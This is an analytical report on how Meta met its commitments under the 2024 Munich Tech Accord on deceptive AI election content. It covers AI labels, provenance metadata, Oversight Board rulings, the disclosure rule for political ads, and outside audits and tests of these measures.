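# Meta's record under the 2024 Munich Tech Accord on deceptive AI in elections

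## What Meta signed in Munich and how it accounted for it

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections is a voluntary agreement that 20 technology companies announced on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political leaders and security officials. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, signed it alongside Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Seven more companies joined later. More than 40 countries were holding elections that year, and AI fakes had already reached voters. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) described robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice to discourage voting in the New Hampshire primary, and fake recordings of a Slovak candidate discussing rigging an election.

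Meta says it has honoured the accord mainly through labels on AI-made posts, a disclosure rule for political ads, and public reporting. Whether these measures amount to compliance depends first on the accord's wording, which left each company to decide a great deal for itself.

### What the accord covers

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive AI election content as convincing AI-made audio, video or images that fake candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that misinform voters about when, where or how they can vote. The definition doesn't cover text, such as a chatbot's written answer giving the wrong polling date, or cheapfakes, which are misleading media made by ordinary editing without AI. The signatories acknowledged that cheapfakes can serve the same purposes but made no specific promise about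 them.

The commitments apply to large public platforms and to open foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that outsiders can download and build on. They exclude models and demos intended for research or mainly for business customers. That exclusion hardly helps Meta, because its social networks and consumer image generator are plainly in scope. So are its open Llama models, although they write text, which the definition does not cover.

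The companies undertook all of this "through 2024". An election in January 2025 was already beyond the accord's reach.

### Eight commitments and how a company could fail them

Of the eight steps, the promise to assess models is the closest to a yes-or-no commitment. Each company said it would assess its in-scope models for the risk that people would use them to make deceptive AI election content. A company that ran no such assessment would have broken this promise, but outsiders might never learn of it because no company had to publish the results.

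A company could also break the promise of transparency to the public, but only by saying almost nothing. The accord's examples are publishing a policy, giving updates on provenance research (work on recording where a piece of media came from) and telling the public about other actions, none of which requires the company to publish any numbers.

The wording on technology is softer. Companies would be "supporting" the development of tools that identify AI images or certify authentic ones, "continuing to invest" in provenance, and "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to AI-made media "as appropriate". A firm with even one research team on the subject could probably meet these terms.

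Much the same is true of the two commitments that matter most on a social network. Platforms are "seeking to detect" deceptive AI election content, which "might include" using detection software, reading the markers that AI companies put in their files, letting creators disclose their use of AI, or taking reports from the public. Platforms are also "seeking to appropriately address" the content, but only what they have detected. This "may include" publishing policies and adding context. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, initially read the pledges as including the removal of deceptive content when needed. The text does not mention removal, and O'Brien and Swenson correctly reported that the companies had not committed to ban or remove deepfakes.

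Under the remaining commitments, companies would share best practices with one another, explore ways to share tools, continue to engage with civil society and academics, and support efforts to make the public harder to deceive. A company that shared nothing would fail to meet these commitments, but the accord does not specify how much sharing is enough.

The signatories listed "Evaluation" among the accord's seven goals. They meant collective efforts to learn from the outcomes of dealing with deceptive content, but they did not commit to measuring any outcome.

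Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the accord's looseness. O'Brien and Swenson reported that he thought each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and did not want to impose rigid rules on them. He had a point, since the signatories ranged from social networks to a chip designer, and a stricter text would probably have attracted fewer of them. But the loose terms gave critics no standard to hold anyone to. By May 2024, according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024), the Brennan Center was calling the pledges "entirely unenforceable". Its analyst Larry Norden and the scholar David Evan Harris had asked for monthly public reports and suggested that companies disclose how much election content they blocked.

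### What Meta was already doing

Several of the measures Meta later reported under the accord are older than the accord.

- **2018:** Meta begins requiring a "paid for by" notice on political and social issue ads and storing them in the Ad Library, its public archive.
- **2023:** Meta's image generator launches with a visible "Imagined with AI" label and an invisible watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect and people cannot.
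- **November 2023:** Meta announces the disclosure rule for political ads. It takes effect in January 2024.
- **6 February 2024:** Meta announces that it will label AI images from other companies' generators.
- **16 February 2024:** Meta signs the accord.
- **April 2024:** Meta announces labels for a wider range of video, audio and images.
- **May 2024:** The labels on other companies' images start to appear, along with a tool for self-disclosure, in which users tell Meta that their content is AI-made.
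- **September 2024:** Meta joins the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a standard for provenance metadata, the information in a media file that says how it was made.

The ad rule was in force before anyone signed the accord, and Meta had announced the first labelling plan ten days before the signing. The wider labels came afterwards, but the accord was not the only pressure behind them. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds and which independently reviews its content decisions and recommends policy changes, had also urged Meta to label altered media.

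The dates alone don't establish whether the accord prompted Meta's actions, because the large platforms were drafting it in the weeks before Munich and Meta may have timed its February announcement with the accord in mind. The signatories wrote that they would build on existing efforts, so Meta was within the terms when it counted older work. Still, the accord's clearest possible addition to Meta's existing plans was an obligation to account for them publicly.

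### Three requests for an account

Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the first request on 14 May 2024, when he wrote to all 26 companies that had signed by then. He had already told reporters that it was time for the companies to "show us the beef". *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024) lists the nine questions he asked them to answer by 24 May. Warner wrote that the accord's impact would be measured in the "efficacy – and durability" of what the companies did.

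Meta (2024) replied on 11 June in a letter from Kevin Martin, its vice-president for North America policy. The letter described the labels, the watermarks, the ad rule and third-party fact-checking. In the fact-checking programme, outside organisations give posts ratings such as False or Altered, and Meta then shows those posts to fewer people. Fact-checkers can rate a picture without establishing how it was made, so the programme covers cheapfakes, which the accord does not.

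The letter is full of figures, and they are nearly all inputs: around 40,000 people working on safety and security, more than $20 billion spent since 2016, nearly 100 fact-checking partners, more than 60 languages. Meta did not say how many posts it had labelled or how many undisclosed AI ads it had caught. Some of Warner's questions got no real answer:

- Warner asked what engagement rate Meta's public education efforts had achieved. Meta listed the efforts and gave no rate.
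- Warner asked whether Meta would take part in a common database of violating content. Meta described its work with industry groups and said neither yes nor no.
- Warner asked what classifiers Meta was building to recognise AI-made media. Meta referred back to its first answer, which covers markers and self-disclosure and names no classifier for files that carry neither.

Meta was more candid about the limits of its approach. It conceded that nobody could yet identify all AI-generated content and that people can remove invisible markers. Warner published 19 companies' replies on 7 August, according to MeriTalk (2024). Meta's reply included almost no information that would help anyone apply Warner's own test of efficacy.

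Meta next reported its work on the accord's website, in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), which covers February to September. It added several items to what it had told Warner. It said it had carried out "extensive red teaming exercises", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with internal and external experts. It also said it had released open-source tools for watermarking AI images and detecting AI audio, and an updated version of LlamaGuard, its content moderation model. It reported the C2PA seat as well. Under the ad rule, Meta said it would reject ads whose sponsors failed to disclose, but it did not say whether it had rejected any. It also said it would make the "AI info" label less visible on posts that AI had only edited, by moving it into the post's menu.

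Meta wrote in the same update that it had kept itself accountable "through public transparency". Its entry contains no count of posts, ads or fact-checks.

The Brennan Center made the last request on 18 December 2024, after the US election, asking companies for a written statement on each numbered commitment by 16 January 2025. Twelve companies responded, but Meta did not. The published emails, which run alphabetically from Amazon (2025), include none from Meta, and the Brennan Center's tables record "No submission" for it. Why Meta did not respond is unknown. A reply need not have taken much work, since Google's answer on the accord only referred the Brennan Center to its September update.

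### The Brennan Center's grades

The Brennan Center published its evaluation, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI*, in February 2025. For each of the three occasions, it graded every company on all eight commitments as met, partially met, or not met. Commitments a company did not report on counted as not met. The graders accepted the companies' claims as truthful and used no outside information to check them. They gave "met" when a company described specific actions that covered most of the accord's own examples, and they were stricter about commitments with firmer wording. The composite score was the best of the three grades.

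Even on these generous terms, the industry did poorly. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85 percent of companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website or answered the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments.

Meta did better than most. The tables in Brennan Center (2025) give it these grades:

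| Commitment | Letter to Warner | September update | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology | Met | Met | Met |
| Assess models | Not met | Partially met | Partially met |
| Detect content | Met | Met | Met |
| Address content | Met | Met | Met |
| Share across the industry | Partially met | Met | Met |
| Transparency to the public | Met | Met | Met |
| Engage civil society and experts | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met |
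| Public awareness | Met | Not met | Met |

The weak result on assessing models deserves the most attention, because that is the commitment a company could most clearly fail. Meta did not mention the commitment to Warner. None of the nine questions covered it, though Anthropic described its election tests anyway. In September, Meta's only statement on it was the sentence about red-teaming, and the graders marked Meta down for offering no details or examples concerning deceptive AI election content. Meta may well have run such tests, but that sentence is the only public evidence of them.

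The "met" for transparency is harder to accept. For the letter, the graders credited Meta with its reports on hostile influence networks, its watermarking research and the Ad Library, which had existed since 2018 and would have existed without the accord. Meta's silence in December did not lower its score, because the composite leaves out unanswered requests. Microsoft answered all three requests and finished slightly behind Meta, with six commitments met, one partially met and one not met.

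So the grades are best read as a measure of how fully Meta described its work. The Brennan Center acknowledged that outsiders often could not verify the progress companies reported, because the accord gave independent groups no chance to audit them and set no agreed metrics. It recommended that any future accord include detailed reporting rules and a common fund, paid for by the signatories, for independent audits.

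### No successor for 2025 or 2026

The commitments expired at the end of 2024, and no later accord appears to have replaced them. The convener's page on the agreement, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, mentions a February 2025 roundtable on the accord and the future of AI and elections, but no new agreement. That month, Just Security (2025) warned that protecting democracy from abuses of AI was at risk of "falling by the wayside".

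Senator Mark Warner still cited the expired accord in a letter of 16 March 2026 to Meta and 16 other companies, published in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). He counted it among "some of the only meaningful interventions" ahead of that year's US midterm elections, but called such voluntary efforts imperfect and no substitute for federal law. His reliance on the expired accord suggests that no current agreement had replaced it. Warner asked the companies to commit publicly to new measures, including a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules. This went further than the shared database about which Meta had avoided a direct answer in 2024.

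By then Meta had begun to roll back its fact-checking, one of the measures it had reported to Warner. In August 2026, 19 US lawmakers cited that rollback when they called Meta's safeguards for the midterms inadequate, according to IANS's *US lawmakers slam Meta's election safeguards* (2026). Two weeks before the vote, DiMolfetta's *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that senior Democrats were pressing social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their protections against deceptive AI content.

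## How Meta labels AI images, video and audio in ordinary posts

Meta's labels took much of their present form because of a video that involved no AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Joe Biden, cut from footage of him voting with his adult granddaughter in October 2022. In the original, Biden places an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, as she had instructed, and kisses her on the cheek. The clip looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately, and the caption called him a "sick pedophile".

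On 5 February 2024, eleven days before Meta signed the accord, Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media* (2024) reported the Oversight Board's ruling on the post. The Board agreed with Meta that the post could stay up. Meta's manipulated media policy then banned only video made or altered with AI, and only if it showed people saying words they had not said. The loop was made with ordinary editing, and it showed Biden doing something. The Board also thought the edit too obvious to fool the average viewer.

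It called the policy "incoherent" all the same, because the rules turned on how someone had made a fake and hardly at all on the harm it might do. Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, was most worried that the policy left out audio, which he described as one of the most potent forms of electoral disinformation. The Board made three recommendations:

- Extend the policy to audio, to fakes of people doing things they did not do, and to altered media of every kind, whether or not AI was involved.
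- Define the harms the policy is meant to prevent, such as interference with the right to vote, in a single text. Meta had published two versions with different wording.
- Stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule. Put a label on the media itself instead, and on every identical copy.

The Board preferred labels partly because they restrict speech less than removal does. It also thought Meta could apply them everywhere without waiting for fact-checkers, whose coverage varies by country and language.

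In April 2024, Meta announced that it would label manipulated media instead of removing it, and that it would label a wider range of video, audio and images. The Oversight Board welcomed the change in *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago compared versions of Meta's rules and found that in July 2024 Meta moved the manipulated media section from its list of misinformation to remove to its list of content to label. One drawback was that a convincing AI video of a candidate confessing to a crime, which the old policy would have banned, could now stay up with a notice on it. Meta still removes fakes that break another rule, for example by giving a false voting date.

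Meta only partly accepted the advice to treat cheapfakes, which are made without AI, and AI fakes alike. Its software adds the everyday AI label when a file carries a sign of AI. A second, more prominent label covers any realistic media that someone has digitally altered by any method, but Meta rarely uses it.

### How a post gets a label

Meta's automatic labeling depends on provenance metadata from two standards, C2PA and IPTC. C2PA, also known as Content Credentials, attaches a tamper-evident record to a file, which can name the camera, editing software or AI system behind it. The standard from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news industry body, includes a field called Digital Source Type, which an AI generator can set to "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". When someone uploads a picture, Meta's software checks for such markers and adds the label if it finds one. The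 accord suggests reading these markers as one of several detection methods.

The IPTC reported in February 2024 that images from Meta's own generator carried the IPTC field as well as the visible label and invisible watermark. The watermark is in the pixels, so it is harder to lose than metadata. For images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock, Meta planned to read C2PA and IPTC metadata as those companies adopted it, but the plan did not mention reading their watermarks.

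This automatic detection works only for still images. Meta told the Board, in a case decided in June 2025, that it could not automatically identify AI video or audio. For those, it relies on users, who must declare photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they have digitally created or altered, such as a reel with an AI voiceover. They do not have to declare images or cartoon-style video. An AI image that has lost its metadata therefore goes undetected, and its uploader does not have to disclose it.

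Meta warns of penalties for people who fail to disclose. It later told the Board that it applies these penalties only when its internal teams take up a case of repeated failure, and that the penalties may limit a user's reach or suspend some account features.

The prominent label is for realistic altered media that is especially likely to mislead people about something of public concern. Under its rules, Meta "may" add the label in such cases but doesn't have to. The "High Risk" version says that the content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real, and the "High Risk AI" version says that AI was definitely involved. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply either version, after human review. Neither reduces how widely Meta shows the post, though people who try to reshare it may see a warning.

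### From "Made with AI" to a line in the menu

Meta introduced its label for ordinary posts in May 2024 as "Made with AI". Photographers soon complained that Meta was putting it on real photographs. They had used AI tools in their editing software for small repairs, and the software had accurately recorded this in the metadata. "Made with AI" was still a false description of the pictures, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

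In September, about seven weeks before the US election, Meta moved the label into the post's menu for posts that AI had only edited. Posts that AI had generated kept the label in plain view.

Meta had a reasonable case for the move. It says an editing tool may leave an AI marker after only resizing a picture or changing its colours. A notice on a news photograph that has only had a speck of dust removed could make people doubt a genuine image. People may also stop paying attention to the notice if it appears on enough harmless pictures.

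The amount of AI in a picture is a poor guide to how deceptive it is. Someone can take a real photograph of a rally and use AI to empty the stands or put a candidate next to a criminal. Meta's rule separates images created with AI from those edited with it, so it puts this picture in the same category as the news photograph with the dust removed. The Board had objected to a similar policy in February because it was based on technique.

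Meta's figures suggest that the menu is a bad place for a warning. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that from 1 to 29 October 2024, shortly before the election, "AI info" labels appeared on screen over 380 billion times on Facebook. Users tapped them or otherwise acted on them over 26 million times, or roughly once in 15,000 views. People can read a visible label without tapping it, so the figure doesn't show that they ignored it. But few are likely to open a menu in search of a label they cannot see. The complaint about the label's wording was strong, but Meta had already dealt with it in July, and the argument for also hiding the label was weaker.

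The same figures partly provide a count of labelled posts, which Meta's reporting under the accord had not included. In those 29 days, people saw labels on over 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and over 330 million on Instagram. But the totals do not measure how much AI content went unlabelled, or how much of the labelled content related to an election.

### Five files

To judge the rules by example, suppose five users each post one file after September 2024 without volunteering any information.

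| File | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI image with its metadata intact | "AI info" on the post | Meta's software finds the marker |
| Screenshot of the same image | Probably none | The screenshot is a new file without the marker, and users need not disclose images |
| Real photo retouched with an AI tool | "AI info" in the menu, if the tool left a marker | Meta treats the photo as edited, not generated |
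| Recording in a politician's cloned voice | None, unless Meta's staff step in | Meta does not detect AI audio automatically |
| The looped Biden video | Probably none | It carries no AI marker, and the edit is obvious |

Getting from the first row to the second takes no technical skill. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata, as did cropping. If the image came from Meta's generator, its watermark might survive a screenshot, but it is unclear whether Meta would then add a label.

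Meta's rules require the person who posts the cloned voice to disclose that it is AI-generated, but someone trying to swing an election is especially unlikely to do so. Meta's staff could add a "High Risk AI" label if they noticed the recording in time.

Read literally, the disclosure rule covers any photorealistic video that someone has digitally altered, so a user who posts the Biden loop should declare it. Declaring it would put an "AI info" label on a video made without AI. The "High Risk" label would be more accurate, and Meta can now use it on cheapfakes, which is an improvement on the old policy. But that label requires a high risk of deception, and the Board thought this edit would deceive few people.

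### What outsiders found when they posted AI media

An AI image with its metadata intact should be the easy case. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that Instagram often missed it.

The smallest test, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), used one video. Reporters made it with OpenAI's generator Sora, checked that it carried C2PA metadata, and posted it to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. All eight platforms, including Meta's, stripped out the metadata, so viewers could not check the clip's origin. Meta did not respond to the reporters. It had promised to use C2PA to label images, not video, so the missing label reflected the promise's limited scope more than a breach of it.

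Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger audit in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Meta regularly failed to label content from its own AI tools. The company did not dispute the findings and told Indicator on background that labelling was a work in progress.

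When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent of what they received, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or about 14 percent.

The IPTC's explanation is that Instagram seems to read the IPTC field but not C2PA records, where OpenAI and Google put their AI marker. Meta AI writes only the IPTC field, so Instagram recognised some of Meta's images while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. If this is right, Meta was not following its February 2024 announcement that it would read both standards, despite its seat on the C2PA steering committee. Meta may instead read C2PA records without doing anything visible with them. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator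 that some platforms use the data only internally.

David Evan Harris, the scholar who had pressed for monthly reports under the accord, took the second audit as confirmation that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That seems too sweeping, because LinkedIn and Pinterest had also made voluntary promises and they labelled two-thirds of the material. Instagram's result is better evidence of Meta's priorities than of the value of voluntary promises in general.

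These audits tested ordinary AI content from large companies that mark their output, not election fakes. People who make election fakes can choose tools that leave no marker, so the rate for those fakes could well be lower. The audits also took place after the accord had expired, so they cannot show how many AI images Instagram missed in 2024.

### Fakes that Meta left unlabelled

The best evidence from 2024, the year of the accord, is an audio clip from Iraqi Kurdistan. In October, less than two weeks before the region's parliamentary elections, a media outlet tied to one of the main parties posted the two-minute clip on a Facebook page with about four million followers. In it, two men, supposedly leaders of the rival party, discussed rigging the vote. Reviewers Meta consulted thought the audio was probably synthetic. If so, it fits the accord's definition of deceptive AI election content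 almost exactly.

According to the Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, two users reported the post and Meta closed both reports without review. Meta's election team found three other posts with the same audio, which together had more than 1.5 million views, and gave them the "High Risk" label. It left the reported post, which had about 200,000 views, unlabelled. Meta said that labelling every copy might also label posts debunking the clip. The Board called this "incoherent and unjustifiable", because Meta had agreed after the Biden ruling to label all identical copies. The labels were not available in Sorani Kurdish, although Facebook was.

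Meta's worry about debunkers was legitimate, but it did not require leaving the original accusation alone. In August 2025, eighteen months after the Biden ruling, Meta's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025) announced a sensible compromise. Meta now extends "High Risk" labels to identical copies, except those that people share to condemn or debunk the fake.

A case from the Philippines concerned a cheapfake. After the arrest of former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, a Facebook user shared footage of a Serbian protest to which someone had added chants of "Duterte" and the caption "Netherland". The video looked like a rally for Duterte near the court that was holding him. The Oversight Board agreed in *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* that the post could stay up, but found that it should have had a "High Risk" label.

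Meta said that nobody had escalated the post to the teams that apply the label, which it uses sparingly. It added that the Philippine midterm elections were two months away, leaving enough time for others to correct the record. The Board pointed out that Meta's public rules did not include these criteria and asked Meta to publish them. In *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025), Meta declined, saying the existing text was comprehensive, and promised more internal guidance instead. Meta's rules therefore allow it to label a cheapfake, but users have no way of knowing when it will.

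The Board made its broadest criticism in March 2026, in a case about an AI video posted during the Israel-Iran conflict of June 2025. The video, which supposedly showed destruction in Haifa "live now", drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but no human reviewer looked at it and Meta did not label it. By the time the Board took up the case, Meta thought it was too late for a label to matter. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) concluded that a system so dependent on self-disclosure and rare internal reviews could not cope with the volume of AI content. The Board told Meta to attach C2PA records and watermarks to everything its own AI tools produce, to use the "High Risk" labels far more often, and to report how many it applies each quarter.

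In its answers to the Oversight Board on 8 May 2026, recorded in *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta refused to write separate rules for AI content. It agreed in part to improve its detection tools, its display of C2PA information and the marking of its own AI output. It said it was still assessing whether it could apply "High Risk" labels more often or explain its penalties for non-disclosure. Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, called the refusal a "missed opportunity" in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. He noted that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years.

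### The rules for the 2026 midterms

By then Meta had already set out its approach to that year's US elections. It kept the system for ordinary posts largely as it was in late 2024 (Meta, 2026). Meta applies an "AI info" label to content it detects as AI-generated, requires users to disclose realistic video and audio, and may penalize those who don't. The announcement does not mention the "High Risk" labels. Instagram also began testing a profile label for people who regularly post AI content, but EMARKETER's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* reported that the label was optional.

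Cheapfakes faced weaker checks in the United States than in 2024 because Meta had ended fact-checking there in 2025. The remaining checks were the "High Risk" label, which Meta applies at its discretion, and user-written Community Notes, which appear only when contributors who usually disagree find them helpful.

In an August 2026 letter to Meta, members of Congress reported multiple confirmed deepfakes in the Texas and Georgia Senate races (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). One was a lifelike fabricated video of a Texas candidate that ran as an ad, and Meta's disclosure rule for ads differs from its rule for ordinary posts.

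## The disclosure rule for political ads and the tests of it

Meta requires political advertisers to disclose AI-made images, though it does not require this of ordinary users. It says it will reject an ad if it finds that the advertiser has not disclosed one. Meta announced the rule on 8 November 2023 and brought it into force worldwide on 11 January 2024.

As Meta's *Helping People Understand When AI Or Digital Methods Are Used* (2023) sets out, the rule covers ads about social issues, elections or politics. Advertisers must disclose a photorealistic image or video, or realistic-sounding audio, if someone has digitally created or altered it to do any of the following:

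- show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do
- show a lifelike person who does not exist or an event that never happened, or change footage of a real event
- depict an event that allegedly took place, without being a genuine recording of it

Social Media Today gave the example of an AI-generated image of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, which Ron DeSantis's team used during the Republican primary. To run the image as a Facebook ad after 11 January, the campaign would have had to disclose that it was AI-generated.

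Advertisers do not have to disclose edits that are immaterial to the ad's claim. Meta's examples are resizing, cropping, colour correction and sharpening, but even these must be disclosed if they change the claim. Cropping a photograph of a rally to hide the empty seats should therefore require disclosure. Materiality is a better test than the distinction between generated and edited images that Meta later adopted for ordinary posts. The original rule also applied to alterations made "by AI or other methods", so it went further than the accord by covering cheapfakes.

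When an advertiser discloses, Meta adds a notice to the ad and to its entry in the Ad Library. According to PBS's *To help 2024 voters, Meta says it will begin labeling political ads* (2023), viewers would see the notice when they clicked on the ad. Repeated failure to disclose "may result in penalties", which Meta did not specify.

### Two declarations by the advertiser

The rule works only if the advertiser volunteers that the ad is political and that it contains digitally created or altered media. According to Meta's instructions for software developers, the advertiser first places the campaign in a special category for social issues, elections and politics, then sets a flag on the ad itself. The flag has one value for political ads and another for political ads with digitally created media. It has no value for altered media alone, so an advertiser who does not declare an ad political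 cannot use the flag to disclose that its media is altered.

Dishonest advertisers have good reason to avoid the first declaration, because it requires them to prove their identity, disclose who is paying for the ad, and leave it in the Ad Library for seven years.

In November 2023 Meta also barred political advertisers from using its generative AI tools to make ads. The ban extended to ads about social issues, health, housing and financial services, according to GZERO Media's *New rules for political ads*. Campaigns could still make a fake with another company's software and upload it.

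It also left political ads outside Meta's automatic labelling. In 2024, Meta began to label ads made with its own AI tools (Pavón, 2025, *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*). It did not start automatically detecting other companies' tools in ads until June 2026. So during the year of the accord, the automatic labels applied only to tools that political advertisers were not allowed to use. Meta had to rely on advertisers to disclose their use of AI unless a reviewer or fact-checker intervened.

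### The test during India's election

Two campaign groups, Ekō and India Civil Watch International, tested the rule from 8 to 13 May 2024, during India's general election, by submitting AI-made ads without the required disclosure. They published the test in Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024).

The researchers submitted 22 ads in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada. They based the text on hate speech and false rumours already circulating in India, including calls for violence against Muslims and claims of election fraud. Each ad carried an image made with Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, such as one of a person burning an electronic voting machine. They targeted districts entering the silence period, the 48 hours before polling when India's election rules forbid campaign advertising.

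Meta approved 14 of the ads within 24 hours. Ekō reported that Meta rejected five for hate speech or incitement, and three more because they might be political and the accounts lacked authorisation. None received an AI label. The researchers withdrew all the ads before they were published on Facebook.

In its reply, Meta asked Ekō for details of any content that broke its rules and restated its policies on authorisation, disclosure and fact-checking. It added that India's Election Commission had a priority channel for reporting violations, and ended by pointing to the accord. But Meta's signing of the accord did not explain why its reviewers had approved the 14 ads Ekō had asked about.

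Meta gave a more substantial answer to Storyboard18, an Indian business news outlet. It said that it reviews ads both before and after they go live, using automated and human checks, and that it could not comment on the claims because the researchers had immediately deleted the ads. The deletion did leave no time for the later checks. But an ad timed for the last two days before a vote can do harm before those checks are finished.

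The results are stronger evidence about hate-speech review than about AI detection. Meta should have rejected several of the ads for their text alone. The researchers submitted no matching ads with ordinary photographs, so it is unclear whether the AI images affected Meta's decisions.

The missing labels also did not break a specific promise. On 10 May, while the test was under way, Meta said that its new automatic labels applied to organic content, meaning posts that nobody has paid Meta to show. The separate notice on political ads appears only when the advertiser discloses, and the researchers' dummy accounts lacked the authorisation required for political ads.

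Still, Meta had said it would reject political ads if it determined that the advertiser had failed to disclose altered media. A lifelike picture of a burning voting machine, presented as news, seems to be exactly what the rule covers, but Ekō reported no rejection on that ground. Of the 17 ads that Meta did not reject for hate or incitement, it stopped only three as possibly political. That may be the most important result for the disclosure rule, because the rule never applies to an ad that Meta does not recognise as political.

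### Political ads that nobody declares

Twenty-two ads are too few to show how often this happens. In *Beyond the Guidelines*, Bouchaud and Liénard (2024) used a dataset of all ads targeting EU countries, which Meta provided under the EU's Digital Services Act. They estimated that Meta moderated only 7.7 percent of undeclared political ads across 16 of those countries.

An earlier report, AI Forensics' *No Embargo In Sight* (2024), put the share even lower, at under 5 percent. It also described a pro-Russian propaganda campaign that had reached more than 38 million users in France, Germany, Italy and Poland.

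Both figures limit what the AI rule can achieve, although neither is specific to AI. Suppose advertisers submit 100 political ads containing fabricated footage of candidates and declare none of them political. If Meta catches such ads at the rate Bouchaud and Liénard estimated, it will treat about eight as political. The rest will run as ordinary commercial ads without a "paid for by" notice, and their sponsors will not have to answer the question about altered media.

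More sensitive filters would catch more undeclared campaigning, but they would also block more advertisers who had nothing political to declare. Bouchaud and Liénard found that over 60 percent of the ads Meta moderated as political did not meet the company's own definition.

### Counting the ads that do carry a notice

Even when sponsors follow the rule, their ads are hard to count, as researchers at New York University found when they built the AI Political Archive, a collection of AI uses in political communication. They had hoped that campaigns would send in examples and worked with the American Association of Political Consultants to collect them. Few consultants sent any, perhaps because voters tend to dislike the technology.

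*When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes how research assistants searched political ads in Meta's Ad Library and Google's equivalent by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created". The team tried exporting the ads to search them by keyword, but the exported data did not include the AI notice, and the public spreadsheet of Facebook political ads had no column for it.

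The archive ended up with 71 examples from all sources, including Trump's own AI images on social media and the robocall that imitated Biden, so the total is not a count of disclosures on Meta. The Ad Library yielded some cases that the national press had missed, including county and state campaigns that had disclosed using digital creation tools in their video ads. These cases show that at least some advertisers obeyed the rule, but not what proportion did.

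Brennen and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no field recording whether an ad used synthetic media. Meta would need to collect little or no new data, since its ad system already stores the advertiser's answer as a flag. This looks like the easiest gap to close in Meta's reporting under the accord. With that field, outsiders could have counted every disclosed ad in the 2024 US election in an afternoon, although they would still have had to find the undisclosed ones themselves.

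### Deepfakes from authorised advertisers

Some advertisers declare that their ads are political but don't disclose that they used AI. In October 2024, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism described eight deceptive networks that had placed more than 160,000 election and social issue ads on Meta's platforms. The networks' tactics included undisclosed deepfakes of national politicians. One network took over the Facebook page of a television weather forecaster and ran over 300 ads there, some with AI imitations of Trump and Biden offering free money. People who clicked reached a form that collected their details for telemarketers.

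The ads had a commercial purpose, but they used fake voices of two men who were running for president for much of that period. The ads arguably met the accord's definition of deceptive AI election content, and they clearly fell under Meta's disclosure rule.

Meta told ProPublica that its systems had already disabled "a large portion" of the pages and that it had acted against the rest. By the reporters' count, Meta had acted against roughly 140 of more than 340 pages before they contacted the company. After the later removals, four of the networks still ran over 5,000 ads in October, the month before the US election.

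The problem continued after the accord ended. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, published in October 2025, identified 63 scam advertisers that had run more than 150,600 political ads and spent $49 million on them over the lifetime of their accounts. The nonprofit started from the Ad Library's lists of top political spenders and classed advertisers as scams if they met at least two of five criteria, such as offering government benefits that fact-checkers had identified as fake. The 63 made up about one in five of the top 300 spenders, according to The New York Times' *Spam and Scams Proliferate in Facebook's Political Ads* (2025).

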